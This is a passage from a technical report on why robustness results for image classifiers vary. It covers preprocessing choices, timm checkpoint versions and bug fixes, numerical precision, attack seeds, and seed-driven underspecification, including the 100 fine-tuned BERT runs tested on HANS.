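The likely cause is image size. The settings that Hugging Face now hosts for the fine-tuned BiT-R50x1 and for BiT-R50x3 specify an input of 448 by 448 pixels, no border cropping, and normalization with 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation. If these settings already applied in 2022, the BiT networks in the main tables received a quarter of the pixels that timm specifies. Cropping and normalization changed along with image size, so comparing the two sets of results can't isolate the effect of each change.

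Pinto and colleagues defend the common pipeline by arguing that tuning preprocessing for each model could overfit the test set and that a fair comparison needs one procedure. The overfitting concern is reasonable, since whoever chose timm's settings may have looked at ImageNet validation scores. But a single procedure isn't neutral if it suits some models better than others. ConvNeXt's scores barely change under the common pipeline, presumably because timm's settings for it are nearly the same.

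According to the paper, its conclusions about ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin don't change. This is right for accuracy, since the seven models in those families keep the same order on all four test sets in the table and on ImageNet-V2. But the rankings change considerably when BiT is included. With timm's settings, BiT-R152x4 rises from seventh of 13 to third on ImageNet-A, ViT-L/16 falls from sixth to tenth, and ViT-B/16 drops to last. In the main table, ViT-L/16 beats every BiT model on ImageNet-A by at least 16 points, but with timm's settings four of the six BiT models beat it.

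The appendix also contains a slip. The text gives BiT-R50x1's ImageNet-A result as 38.98%, but the table lists 26.89% for ImageNet-A and 38.98% for ImageNet-R. The claim that this small BiT overtakes ViT-B/16 is true with either number, and anyone with the right checkpoint could confirm which is correct in a few minutes.

### Measures other than accuracy

The claim that the conclusions don't change is weaker for calibration. In the main text, the ViTs have the lowest calibration error on ordinary ImageNet images, led by ViT-B/16 at 1.40%. With timm's settings, BiT-R101x1's error falls from 5.10% to 1.16%, which is now the lowest, followed by ViT-B/16 at 1.39%.

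Pinto and colleagues also measured how well each model's confidence separates its correct predictions from its mistakes, using the prediction rejection ratio. The ratio is 100% if rejecting the least confident predictions first removes every mistake before any correct answer, zero if the order is no better than random, and negative if the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. It differs greatly between the two pipelines, even for models whose accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet-R, Swin-L scores 36.53% in the main table, where it is the only model with a positive value, and −25.43% in the appendix. On ImageNet-A, Swin-L falls from 56.54% to −10.78%, while ViT-B/16 rises from 11.54% to 49.46%.

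Such small changes in the input seem unlikely to have altered the models that much. On ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, the same measure changes by less than a point for every ViT and Swin model. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are the two sets that cover only 200 classes, so the handling of the other 800 is a sensible place to look for an error, but the measure could also be unstable on these sets. Both tables still support the broad conclusion that no model wins everywhere. Which model wins on ImageNet-A, or has a positive score on ImageNet-R, depends on the pipeline, so neither result is reliable until someone recalculates it.

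### Checkpoints the library didn't have

The checkpoints available in the library also affected the choice of image size. timm had ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin checkpoints fine-tuned at 384 by 384 pixels, but the authors found none for BiT, so they used 224-pixel models in the main comparison to keep it fair.

On ImageNet-A, checkpoints fine-tuned at higher resolution score much higher. With timm's settings, ViT-L/16 scores 46.36% at 224 pixels, and the version fine-tuned at 384 pixels scores 63.07%. ConvNeXt-B goes from 52.63% to 63.25%, so its lead over ViT-L/16 shrinks from 6.3 points to 0.2. The checkpoints also differ in other aspects of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, but it shows that a six-point gap between two architectures can depend on which versions someone uploaded.

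The attempt to make the comparison fair may also have failed. If timm's BiT checkpoints already expected 448-pixel images, the 224-pixel comparison put them at a disadvantage, while the appendix gave them four times as many pixels as the 224-pixel Transformers. BiT-R152x4's 58.52% on ImageNet-A looks competitive with those Transformers, but six of the seven models fine-tuned at 384 pixels score higher.

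A second gap in the library limited what Pinto and colleagues could learn about pretraining. They wanted to test models trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but timm often lacked such checkpoints, partly because some of these architectures do badly without the larger ImageNet-21k. The three they found, ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-B, were all less accurate than the versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The differences were large on ImageNet-A: 35.79% against 52.63% for ConvNeXt-B, and 34.39% against 49.88% for Swin-B. Pinto and colleagues sensibly decline to compare the two families on this basis.

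### Which comparisons hold for the unmodified models

The best-supported result is that a CNN can match the strongest Transformers in the study. ConvNeXt-XL has the highest accuracy of the 13 models on ImageNet and on all four shifted sets under both pipelines. It is also larger than any of the Transformers, with 348 million parameters against 304 million for ViT-L/16 and 195 million for Swin-L. ConvNeXt-L, at 196 million, is closer to Swin-L in size, although Pinto and colleagues warn that parameter counts are a poor guide to what a network can do. With timm's settings, ConvNeXt-L leads Swin-L by 0.1 points on ImageNet-R, 0.3 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, and trails it by 0.7 on ImageNet-A. With one checkpoint per model, these margins are too small to show that either design is better, but they are enough to refute a claim that Transformers must be far ahead.

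Pinto and colleagues also tested whether models were more uncertain about unfamiliar images. They mixed 2,000 images from ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the 1,000 classes, with 10,000 ordinary ones. Earlier work had reported a large gap between CNNs and Transformers on this task, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Pinto and colleagues reproduced that gap, then eliminated most of it with the same models by changing which images counted as the positive class. When the unfamiliar images are the positive class, BiT-R50x1 scores 23.30% and ViT-L/16 scores 64.58%. When the ordinary images are, the scores are 90.15% and 97.85%.

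They prefer another measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary one. They prove in the appendix that it doesn't depend on which class counts as positive. On this measure ConvNeXt-XL scores 90.04%, ViT-L/16 90.60%, and BiT-R50x1 only 65.17%. The argument about the metric doesn't depend on a particular checkpoint or seed, so it holds despite the gaps in the documentation.

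It is harder to explain why ConvNeXt does so well. ConvNeXt has no self-attention, so self-attention can't be necessary for this level of robustness. But the models also differ in their training recipes. Pinto and colleagues deliberately kept those differences, whereas *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) had tried to align the recipes. Pinto and colleagues suggest that design components borrowed from Transformers may explain ConvNeXt's robustness, but they call this speculation.

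### The digit test

For the fine-tuned part, Pinto and colleagues adapted an earlier experiment on simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to rely on the easiest useful feature and ignore harder ones. Each picture joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In one class a 0 always appeared with a car, and in the other a 1 always appeared with a truck, so a network could learn the task from the digit, the vehicle or both. The researchers fine-tuned each model for three epochs, and all 13 reached 100% accuracy on new pictures with the same pairings.

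They then broke the pairings by replacing either the digit or the photograph at random. If a network reads only the digit, random digits should reduce its accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, and random photographs should have no effect. Twelve of the models behaved almost exactly like this, with accuracy between 48.14% and 48.75% on random digits and at least 99.64% on random photographs. ViT-L/16 was the only outlier, at 52.79% and 95.66%.

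The two outlying numbers fit together. Let $q$ be the share of pictures with conflicting halves for which a network follows the photograph, and let $m$ be the share for which a random digit happens to agree with the label. If the network makes no other errors and a random photograph conflicts with the digit half the time, its accuracies are

$$
\mathrm{acc}_{\text{random photo}}=1-\frac{q}{2},
\qquad
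\mathrm{acc}_{\text{random digit}}=m+(1-m)\,q.
$$

The first equation gives $q=8.7\%$ for ViT-L/16. The second gives $q=8.5\%$ with $m\approx 48.4\%$, the value suggested by the average of the other 12 models. So this network seems to have followed the vehicle in roughly one conflict out of twelve. Chance in the test set is unlikely to explain this. If the evaluation used CIFAR-10's 2,000 test photographs of cars and trucks, ViT-L/16 made about 87 errors with random photographs, compared with about seven for the next-worst model.

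The study can't show whether another training run would give the same result. The only training detail Pinto and colleagues report is that they fine-tuned for three epochs. The paper and appendix omit the optimizer, learning rate, seed, number of runs, and whether fine-tuning started from the ImageNet-21k weights or the ImageNet-1k versions. The paper doesn't provide the fine-tuned checkpoints either, so others can't check the 52.79% result on the original model. They can only train a new one with settings they choose.

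If someone repeats the fine-tuning and gets 48.5% for ViT-L/16, the first result might have been an accident of the seed, or the learning rate or starting checkpoint might have differed. The seed could matter because a network that reads only the digits and one that also uses the vehicles can both reach 100% training accuracy, which gives little reason to prefer either solution. If the new run gives 53%, the result could reflect something about large Vision Transformers in general or only about this pretrained checkpoint, because the study includes no other large ViT.

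The other 12 models cluster tightly, which is some evidence that ViT-L/16's result isn't a pure accident, since large seed effects would probably have scattered them more. ViT-L/16 also stands out when the unmodified checkpoints are tested on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. It gets 47.19% right, and the next-best model gets 37.19%. This hints at a real difference in how the checkpoint uses images, but the task is different and the checkpoint still comes from the same pretraining run. The paper's attention maps, which show the network concentrating on the digit, come from ViT-B/16, so they can't explain what ViT-L/16 did.

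The digit test supports its main conclusion much better than it supports any reading of the outlier. Pinto and colleagues argue that self-attention alone doesn't protect a network from simplicity bias. One clear example would be enough to show this, and they have three Transformers that relied almost entirely on the digit and a fourth that mostly did. To learn whether ViT-L/16 is less prone to the bias, someone would have to fine-tune it and ViT-B/16 several times each with different seeds, then repeat the runs at other learning rates. At three epochs per run on small pictures, this would take little compute compared with the original pretraining.

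## Why can the same checkpoint give different robustness numbers?

When two groups run the same robustness test and get different numbers, the first thing to check is whether they tested the same weights. If they did, the difference comes from how they prepared the images, how their software and hardware did the arithmetic, or which random choices an attack made. Many of these effects change the result for only a few images in a thousand, but some are larger than the gaps between models that researchers argue over.

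### One name, several networks

Two groups that both tested "ResNet-152" may have tested different checkpoint files. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin et al., 2022) compared 36 image-classification architectures that appear under the same name in at least two of four libraries: torchvision, Keras Applications, the TensorFlow Model Garden and the ONNX Model Zoo. Among the 35 whose ordinary ImageNet accuracy could be compared, 12 had a gap of more than 0.96 points between libraries, and the ten largest gaps ranged from 1.23 to 2.62 points. Torchvision's ResNet-152 has an accuracy of 78.31%, compared with 76.6% for the Keras version. Even torchvision's smaller ResNet-101, at 77.37%, is more accurate than the Keras ResNet-152.

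Montes and colleagues used the libraries' published accuracies instead of remeasuring them. A gap between libraries may therefore come from the weights, the architecture or each library's own test procedure. No library was reliably best. Torchvision, for example, had the highest accuracy for 48% of the shared architectures it offers and the lowest for 41%.

In some cases even the architectures differed. Torchvision's AlexNet has 64 filters in its first layer instead of the 96 in the original paper, and it lacks the paper's normalization layers. The ONNX Model Zoo distributed SqueezeNet 1.1 under the name SqueezeNet 1.0, although version 1.1 needs less than half the computation. The Model Garden's ResNet V2 networks take images of 299 by 299 pixels instead of the original 224 by 224. The Keras version of ResNet-50 V2 also differs from the published design, but it is slightly more accurate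 than the ONNX version and needs less computation. Montes and colleagues did not test robustness, but 2.62 points of ordinary accuracy is more than the effective robustness of any of the leading models in the study by Taori and colleagues.

A library may offer many checkpoints that share the same architecture and code. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025), by April 2023 timm offered ResNet-50 weights from seven training recipes in one study, *ResNet Strikes Back*, along with torchvision's original and newer weights. A paper could therefore call any of at least nine checkpoints "ResNet-50 from timm". The choice matters because differently trained ResNet-50s differ in robustness.

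Libraries have three main ways to tell such files apart:

- timm adds a tag after the architecture's name, as in `resnet50d.ra4_e3600_r224_in1k`. It introduced these tags in a pre-release in December 2022. If a user gives only the architecture, timm loads the first set of weights in its default list for that architecture, according to a copy of its upgrade notes on GitVerse, a code-hosting site.
- Torchvision numbers its weights. For ResNet-50, `IMAGENET1K_V1` is the original and `IMAGENET1K_V2` comes from a newer recipe. The label `DEFAULT` selects the set that torchvision currently recommends, which may change between versions.
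- The Hugging Face Hub keeps each model in a repository with a history. Every saved change, or commit, has its own identifier, and a user can ask for the files as they stood at that commit. Without such a request, the user gets the latest version.

Only the commit specifies the file's exact contents. A timm tag identifies a set of weights but only loosely indicates how they were trained. In Hugging Face's *HParams*, timm's maintainer writes that the tags relate models "(roughly)" to a family of training settings, and that he does not have a record of every instance.

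### Weights that changed under an old name

timm's maintainers have replaced or updated the weights of existing models several times. The release notes from Hugging Face record new weights for RepViT in October 2023, for InternViT-300M in February 2025 and for TNT in May 2025. InternViT had been in the library for only four months. These entries establish that a model's weights can change while the model stays in the library. They don't establish that an old script would silently load the new file, because the maintainers may have kept the old weights under a separate tag.

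An older case gives stronger evidence that a model name was reused for a different network. *Archived changes*, OpenI's copy of timm's earlier release notes, reports that the maintainers removed the "t" ResNet variants and relabeled the "tn" variants as "t". One of the removed models, `seresnext26t_32x4d`, had trained weights. If its "tn" counterpart took over the name, as the entry suggests, the same line of code would have loaded different networks before and after the update.

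The code can also change along with the weights. timm added MobileNetV5 in late June 2025. Less than two weeks later, the maintainers added a bias term to its first layer and switched to an approximate version of its activation function, to match updated official weights. According to Hugging Face's release notes, the bias term broke compatibility with the old weights. In April 2023, the maintainers had also replaced a special layer in TResNet with a standard one and modified the stored weights to match. A complete description of a tested model needs the versions of both the weights and the code, because the classifier depends on both.

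Papers often give neither the checkpoint's tag nor the library version. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures how well classifiers cope with images that a generator has altered to mislead them. Its appendix lists seven timm models as ResNet50, ViT, DeiT, Twins, Visformer, Swin and ConvNeXt. It cites the paper behind each architecture and gives one link, to the model code on the "master" branch of timm's repository. A branch changes with every update, and timm's maintainers had already renamed this one "main" in October 2022. The list doesn't give a tag, a library version, or even a size for the ViT or Swin, although the same appendix identifies the image generator by its exact checkpoint name, `vqgan_imagenet_f16_16384`.

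The published accuracies don't show which checkpoints produced the study's robustness scores of 40.11% for ResNet50 and 67.26% for Swin. These scores are accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on ordinary images. On ordinary ImageNet images, Zhang and colleagues report 76.26% accuracy for ResNet50, while timm's documentation lists 79.038% for the ResNet-50 that its maintainer trained. The study may have used a different checkpoint, or its preprocessing may have lowered the accuracy.

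### From the image file to the network's input

Even with identical weights and model code, two groups may feed the network different inputs. The differences can begin with image decoding. A JPEG doesn't store pixel values directly, so a decoder has to reconstruct them. Decoders may round differently, so the same file can produce pixel values that differ by about one level on the scale from 0 to 255. These differences should rarely change a prediction. One level is a quarter of what RobustBench allows an attacker on ImageNet, but rounding errors aren't chosen to do as much damage as possible, as an attacker's changes are.

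Decoding matters more when researchers save attacked images and reload them. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include the attacker's changes. The network may then label the reloaded image correctly and look more robust than it is.

The next step, resizing, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. Bilinear interpolation averages a two-by-two group of pixels. If it shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones but is computed from only four. Fine patterns such as fur or fabric can then turn into false stripes or speckle. Antialiasing prevents this by averaging over a wider area. Some image libraries antialias by default and others don't, so "bilinear, 224 pixels" can produce different inputs from the same image.

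When Croce and colleagues extended RobustBench to ImageNet, the same model's ordinary accuracy varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of their 5,000 test images, between versions of PyTorch and torchvision. They suspected small changes in preprocessing functions such as resizing, which are probably the cause. They saw nothing similar on the other datasets, which fits this explanation because CIFAR images are already the size that the networks expect. To prevent the problem, they fixed the versions at PyTorch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2.

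The drop of eight images is a net figure, so more than eight predictions may have changed. For example, 20 could have become wrong while 12 became right. Croce and colleagues expected the ranking and the overall level of robustness to stay the same across versions. That seems likely for models that are several points apart, but a change of 0.16 points could reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The measurement covers only ordinary accuracy, so the effect on robust accuracy could be smaller or larger.

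Moving a model to other software can cause larger losses in accuracy. When timm's maintainer converted Google's MaxViT weights from TensorFlow, some of the high-resolution models lost more accuracy than he expected. He wrote in the Hugging Face notes that he might have missed a detail, and that these models seemed sensitive to small differences in preprocessing.

After resizing, the software usually crops the image to its centre. A common setting keeps 87.5% of the shorter side, which removes objects near the edge and makes the rest fill more of the frame. Crop and resolution often change together. In July 2024, timm published results for three tiny software-test networks at 160 pixels with the 87.5% crop and at 192 pixels with no border removed. Accuracy was 0.7 to 1.3 points higher at the second setting, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from the crop.

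The effect of test resolution is clearer. Hugging Face lists results at two test sizes for one checkpoint of ResNet-50-D, a variant of ResNet-50. It scores 80.952% at 224 pixels and 81.838% at 288, a gain of 443 correctly classified images out of 50,000. The checkpoint's tag suggests that the maintainer trained it at 224 pixels, which would mean the higher score comes from a size not used in training.

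Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why this can happen. Training usually takes random crops of many sizes, whereas testing takes one fixed central crop, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. A higher test resolution can reduce the mismatch. They tested their models at eight resolutions from 64 to 768 pixels, with no change to the weights, and the effect depended heavily on the test set:

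- On ImageNet-A, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes, the best resolution gave most models significantly higher accuracy than the default.
- On ImageNet-V2, a higher resolution often helped slightly.
- On ImageNet-C, the training resolution was often best. These images come already cropped to 224 pixels, so enlarging them adds no information.

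Two groups using the same checkpoint file could therefore get similar results on ImageNet-C but different results on ImageNet-A. In an extreme example, BiT models in the study by Pinto and colleagues gained up to 28 points on ImageNet-A under other preprocessing settings. The gains that Djolonga and colleagues report are somewhat optimistic because they picked the best resolution after seeing the test results, which they acknowledge nobody could do in practice without labelled images from the new distribution. They also fine-tuned networks at the test resolution, often with further gains, but that produces new checkpoints.

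Normalization comes last. For each colour channel, the software subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$
x'=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.
$$

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ImageNet normalization for the red channel uses a mean of $\mu=0.485$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.229$, which gives values from −2.12 to 2.25. Some models, including the BiT checkpoints, use 0.5 for both, which gives values from −1 to 1. Applying the ImageNet settings to one of these models more than doubles the intended contrast of its input. The mistake is easy to miss because the code runs without an error and the model may still classify most images correctly. Zhang and colleagues used the ImageNet settings for all their ImageNet models, which would have had this effect on any checkpoint that required 0.5.

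Normalization can also weaken an attack. The ImageNet limit of 4/255 applies to pixel values before normalization. If a researcher applies the same limit to the normalized red values, the original red values change by at most $4/255\times 0.229$, or about 0.9/255. This is less than a quarter of the intended limit, so the measured robust accuracy will be too high.

Croce and colleagues treat preprocessing as part of the model, so someone who runs a checkpoint from RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboards at another resolution is testing a different entry. Each entry may use its own cropping and resolution, but the limit on how much an attacker can change each colour value is the same for all. An attacker can change almost three times as many pixels in a 384×384 input as in a 224×224 one, so the attacks are not fully comparable across models, as they concede.

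### Numerical precision

A checkpoint's results can change with the precision of the numbers used to run it. Networks usually work with 32-bit numbers, but 16-bit formats are faster and need less memory, and timm's example commands for measuring accuracy use a mixture of the two. One popular 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 1/16. If a network gives the correct class a score of 8.31 and another class 8.29, bfloat16 stores both as 8.3125, so the two classes tie. Rounding the final scores matters only when the top scores are nearly equal, but rounding errors inside the network can build up from layer to layer.

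A timm fix from 25 September 2026 addresses errors of this kind. Some newer Vision Transformers use rotary position embeddings, which encode a patch's position by rotating pairs of internal values through an angle. Around 10 radians, bfloat16 can only represent angles in steps of about 0.06 radians (3.6 degrees), compared with about a millionth of a radian in the 32-bit format. timm now keeps the relevant frequencies and coordinates in at least 32 bits, and the maintainer warns on PyPI that this can change the outputs of low-precision models.

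The fix could affect anyone who converts a network of this type, such as EVA-02 or DINOv3, to a 16-bit format before testing it. For the subgroup with "mixed" rotary embeddings, it could also affect runs in automatic mixed precision, where the software chooses the format for each operation. It doesn't affect ResNets or the original Vision Transformers, which have no rotary embeddings. A run entirely in 32 bits should give the same result as before.

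The maintainer does not say how much the accuracy changes, but even a tiny change could alter a ranking. Hugging Face lists the two best large models in the RoPE-ViT family at 84.840% and 84.828%, a difference of six images.

### Images that affect their neighbours

A classifier's prediction for one image shouldn't depend on which other images happen to be in the same batch, the group that the hardware processes together. In many networks this is true only in evaluation mode. Batch normalization, a common type of layer, rescales each internal value $z$ as

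$$
\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}+b,
$$

where $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In evaluation mode, the mean $m$ and variance $v$ are fixed values stored in the checkpoint. In training mode, the layer calculates them from the current batch. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* warns that timm returns a model in training mode, so the user has to switch it.

If a researcher leaves batch normalization in training mode during evaluation, the predictions will change with the batch size and the order of the images. This can raise the score when a batch contains only foggy images, because the layer rescales its values to suit fog. The result would then measure a model that adapts to the test data, not the fixed checkpoint that the study claims to test.

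The switch doesn't protect against mistakes in the model code. On 13 October 2026, timm's maintainers fixed a bug in GCViT, a Transformer that processes an image in windows, using a summary of the whole image to guide each one. The summary, called a global query, "mixed images within a batch", according to PyPI. The bug could have affected any ordinary GCViT evaluation with more than one image per batch, whether the images were clean or shifted.

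The effect on accuracy is hard to guess, and the maintainers don't report it. Evaluation scripts often read ImageNet's validation images in class order, so an image's neighbours usually show the same kind of object. Information from those neighbours might do little harm or even help. Shuffling the images would remove any such benefit and could change the score for the same weights. Attacks would also be affected, because a perturbation's success could depend on the other images in the batch.

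The October 2025 check of timm's published results may not have been able to catch the GCViT bug. Comparing software versions can't reveal an error that all of them share, and the release notes don't show when this bug first appeared.

### A resize that should have done nothing

Another October fix concerns `set_input_size()`, the timm function that prepares a model for a different resolution. In some Swin S3 and SwinV2 models, calling it with the model's existing size changed the outputs. According to the notes for 9 October 2026, such a call now does nothing.

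The bug did not affect anyone who loaded one of these models and ran it directly, but a script that set the input size for every model could have triggered it. Two groups might therefore have used the same weights, images, resolution and library version and still got different results. Readers would need the evaluation code to explain the difference, because the listed settings would be the same.

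The notes for the same date also list a corrected interpolation method for central crops, but it affects only non-square inputs, so an ordinary test at 224 by 224 pixels is unchanged. Other fixes affect only training. In October 2025, timm 1.0.21 introduced a bug that ignored the chosen starting values for a type of layer called LayerScale, and the next release fixed it in early November. Training a new network with that version may have produced a different result from the same recipe. Evaluations of existing checkpoints were unaffected because loading a finished checkpoint replaces those starting values.

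Two later fixes also matter to researchers who save and share their own models. Until 13 October 2026, timm's export function for the Hugging Face Hub could record an outdated test image size, so anyone who used the stored settings could have tested the model at the wrong resolution. The 3 November release fixed a bug in several model families that could put a normalization layer in the wrong place when a user changed the classifier, exported the model and loaded it again, a common sequence after fine-tuning.

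### Hardware and attack seeds

Hardware can change a result because the order of additions matters in limited precision. In the 32-bit format, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The differences are normally tiny, so they change a classifier's prediction only if its top scores are nearly equal. Croce and colleagues report that such variation did not affect accuracy on their corruption benchmarks. Text generation is more sensitive to these differences.

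Timing errors could affect the results more. To save time, timm's data loader can copy the next batch to the GPU while the network is still processing the current one. If the two operations aren't properly synchronized, the network might read the wrong data. The maintainers fixed bugs in this part of the loader in June 2025 and September 2026, but did not report whether any accuracy figures had been wrong.

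Attacks also use randomness by design; AutoAttack, for example, starts its searches from random points. Croce and colleagues ran the full evaluation with four seeds on each of four checkpoints. The table shows the average robust accuracy and the standard deviation across seeds, which is also given as a number of test images.

| Test set and type of limit | Checkpoint | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation | In images |
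|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change per value | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 1.6 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, total size of change | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 0 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100, largest change per value | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 1.8 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet, largest change per value | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 0.5 of 5,000 |

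If two groups run AutoAttack on one of these checkpoints and their results differ by half a point, the attack seed is almost certainly not the cause. Different attack settings are a more plausible cause. For a separate analysis, Croce and colleagues used an attack with fewer steps and target classes, and its results differed from the full evaluation by less than half a point on average. Four checkpoints are a small sample, and results may vary more across attack seeds for models on which AutoAttack is unreliable, such as the one by Xiao and colleagues. These figures also don't measure the effect of the training seed, since the weights stayed the same.

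### Keeping old files usable

None of these checks is possible if the checkpoint is no longer available. Since May 2023, timm has downloaded most of its weights by default from the Hugging Face Hub, which had 1,132 of the library's models at that point. If the owner of a repository deletes it, a commit identifier no longer helps, and others can repeat the test only if someone kept a copy. They would also need a way to verify that the copy is genuine, such as a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) published in the original study.

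In 2021 the RobustBench checkpoints took up about 24 GB, and Croce and colleagues stored them on a Google Drive plan that cost two dollars a month. They kept their own copies so that the models would stay available. This protects users if the original authors take their files down, but access then depends on the maintainers' storage account.

The code for loading a checkpoint can also stop working while the file remains online. In September 2025, timm changed the tags of its new DINOv3 models from `lvd_1689m` to `lvd1689m` four days after adding them, so a script written in those four days may use a name that the library no longer lists. In March 2026, timm began loading all checkpoints in a restricted mode by default, because older checkpoint files can contain code as well as weights. The restriction protects users from malicious code, but it may also block a harmless file that contains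 unusual objects.

Repeating RobustBench's original ImageNet setup exactly requires PyTorch 1.7.1, but the oldest PyTorch version in timm's automated tests at the end of 2025 was 1.13. Researchers may therefore be unable to test a new timm model under the original RobustBench conditions.

timm also depends heavily on its creator, Ross Wightman, who has left Hugging Face. He mentioned his departure in the notes for version 1.0.26, in March 2026. According to PyPI, five more releases had followed by 3 November, and the library was still adding models with weights on the Hub.

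## How much does robustness vary between training runs that differ only in the random seed?

Changing the attack seed barely affects a checkpoint's robust accuracy, but the effect of changing the training seed depends heavily on the test. Runs of the same recipe typically differ by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images. But on one test of sentence understanding, runs with nearly equal scores on the usual test scored anywhere from 0% to 66%. You can't tell from a public checkpoint's ordinary accuracy how different another run might have been.

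### Why tied networks can come apart

Suppose nearly every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. A network can learn to identify cows by the animal itself or by the grass, and either cue works on ordinary test photographs from the same source. Only the first works on a photograph of a cow on a beach. As with the digits and vehicles in the test by Pinto and colleagues, training does little to favor one cue over the other, so which one the network learns may depend on the initial weights or the order of the images.

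D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution $P$. Let $\mathcal F$ be all the networks that an architecture can represent, $\ell$ the loss, and $\tau$ a small tolerance. The near-best candidates are then

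$$
\mathcal F^*=\Big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ R_P(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}R_P(g)+\tau\Big\},
\qquad R_P(f)=\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].
$$

The members of $\mathcal F^*$ show no difference in ordinary performance, but they may behave differently on shifted data. Nothing in the procedure favours the ones that behave well there.

Some failures under shift should appear whatever the seed. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification, where a defect may appear in one run and not in the next, with a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. In a medical example of such a conflict, doctors had drawn ink around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network relied on the ink. The best possible network for those photographs would use the ink too, so a new seed should give the same defect, and a tester could find it in any one checkpoint.

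D'Amour and colleagues train several networks that differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the seed, check that they perform about equally well on ordinary data, and then run "stress tests", a category that includes ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. If performance drops by about the same amount in every network, the seed doesn't explain it, but drops of different sizes mean that the training procedure is underspecified. The team found such differences between networks in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

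There is also direct evidence that image classifiers with similar ordinary accuracy can rely on different parts of a picture. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) fine-tuned Vision Transformers on only 1,500 images, with a loss that penalized reliance on the background. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell slightly. Because the new loss caused this change, rather than a different seed, the experiment shows only that both kinds of classifier exist. Measuring how often seeds alone produce each kind would require many runs of the same recipe.

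### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. BERT is a language model that Google released as a checkpoint for others to fine-tune. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Only the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples changed between runs. Because BERT labels text instead of writing it, the experiment leaves out the randomness of text generation.

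On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels, on average.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test set called HANS to check for three shortcuts. A model might predict that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, any unbroken stretch of its words, or any complete grammatical unit inside it. The first shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. For each shortcut, HANS includes examples where it gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows percent accuracy over the 100 runs.

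| Shortcut | Right answer? | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | Yes | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Unbroken stretch | Yes | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Grammatical unit | Yes | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Same words | No | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Unbroken stretch | No | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Grammatical unit | No | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Scores in five of the six categories are fairly stable, largely because nearly every run uses the shortcut and so scores close to 100% where it works and close to zero where it fails. The runs differ most in how much they rely on shared words. On examples that swap two nouns, such as "the doctor" and "the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%.

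In the same category, however, no run scored above 4% on passive pairs such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor". Someone who tested only one of these models would have been right to conclude that the recipe fails on passives, but could have inferred little about how the other 99 models score on swaps.

An average can also vary little between seeds when some of its components vary a lot. Accuracy in the last row of the table ranges only from 3% to 24%, but that category includes sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which doesn't imply that the senators ran. Accuracy on sentences of this type ranged from 14% to 70%. The category average varies less because it includes other sentence types on which nearly every run failed. An average over many image corruptions could hide seed effects in the same way.

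All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating the pretraining as well would increase the variation. They released the weights from all 100 runs, which is rare for recipes in a model library, so others can study how the results vary without training any models.

### Real differences and test-set luck

A range of 66 points shows that the models differ. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because two equally good networks will fail on different borderline images and so get different scores on any finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to separate this chance variation from real differences between runs.

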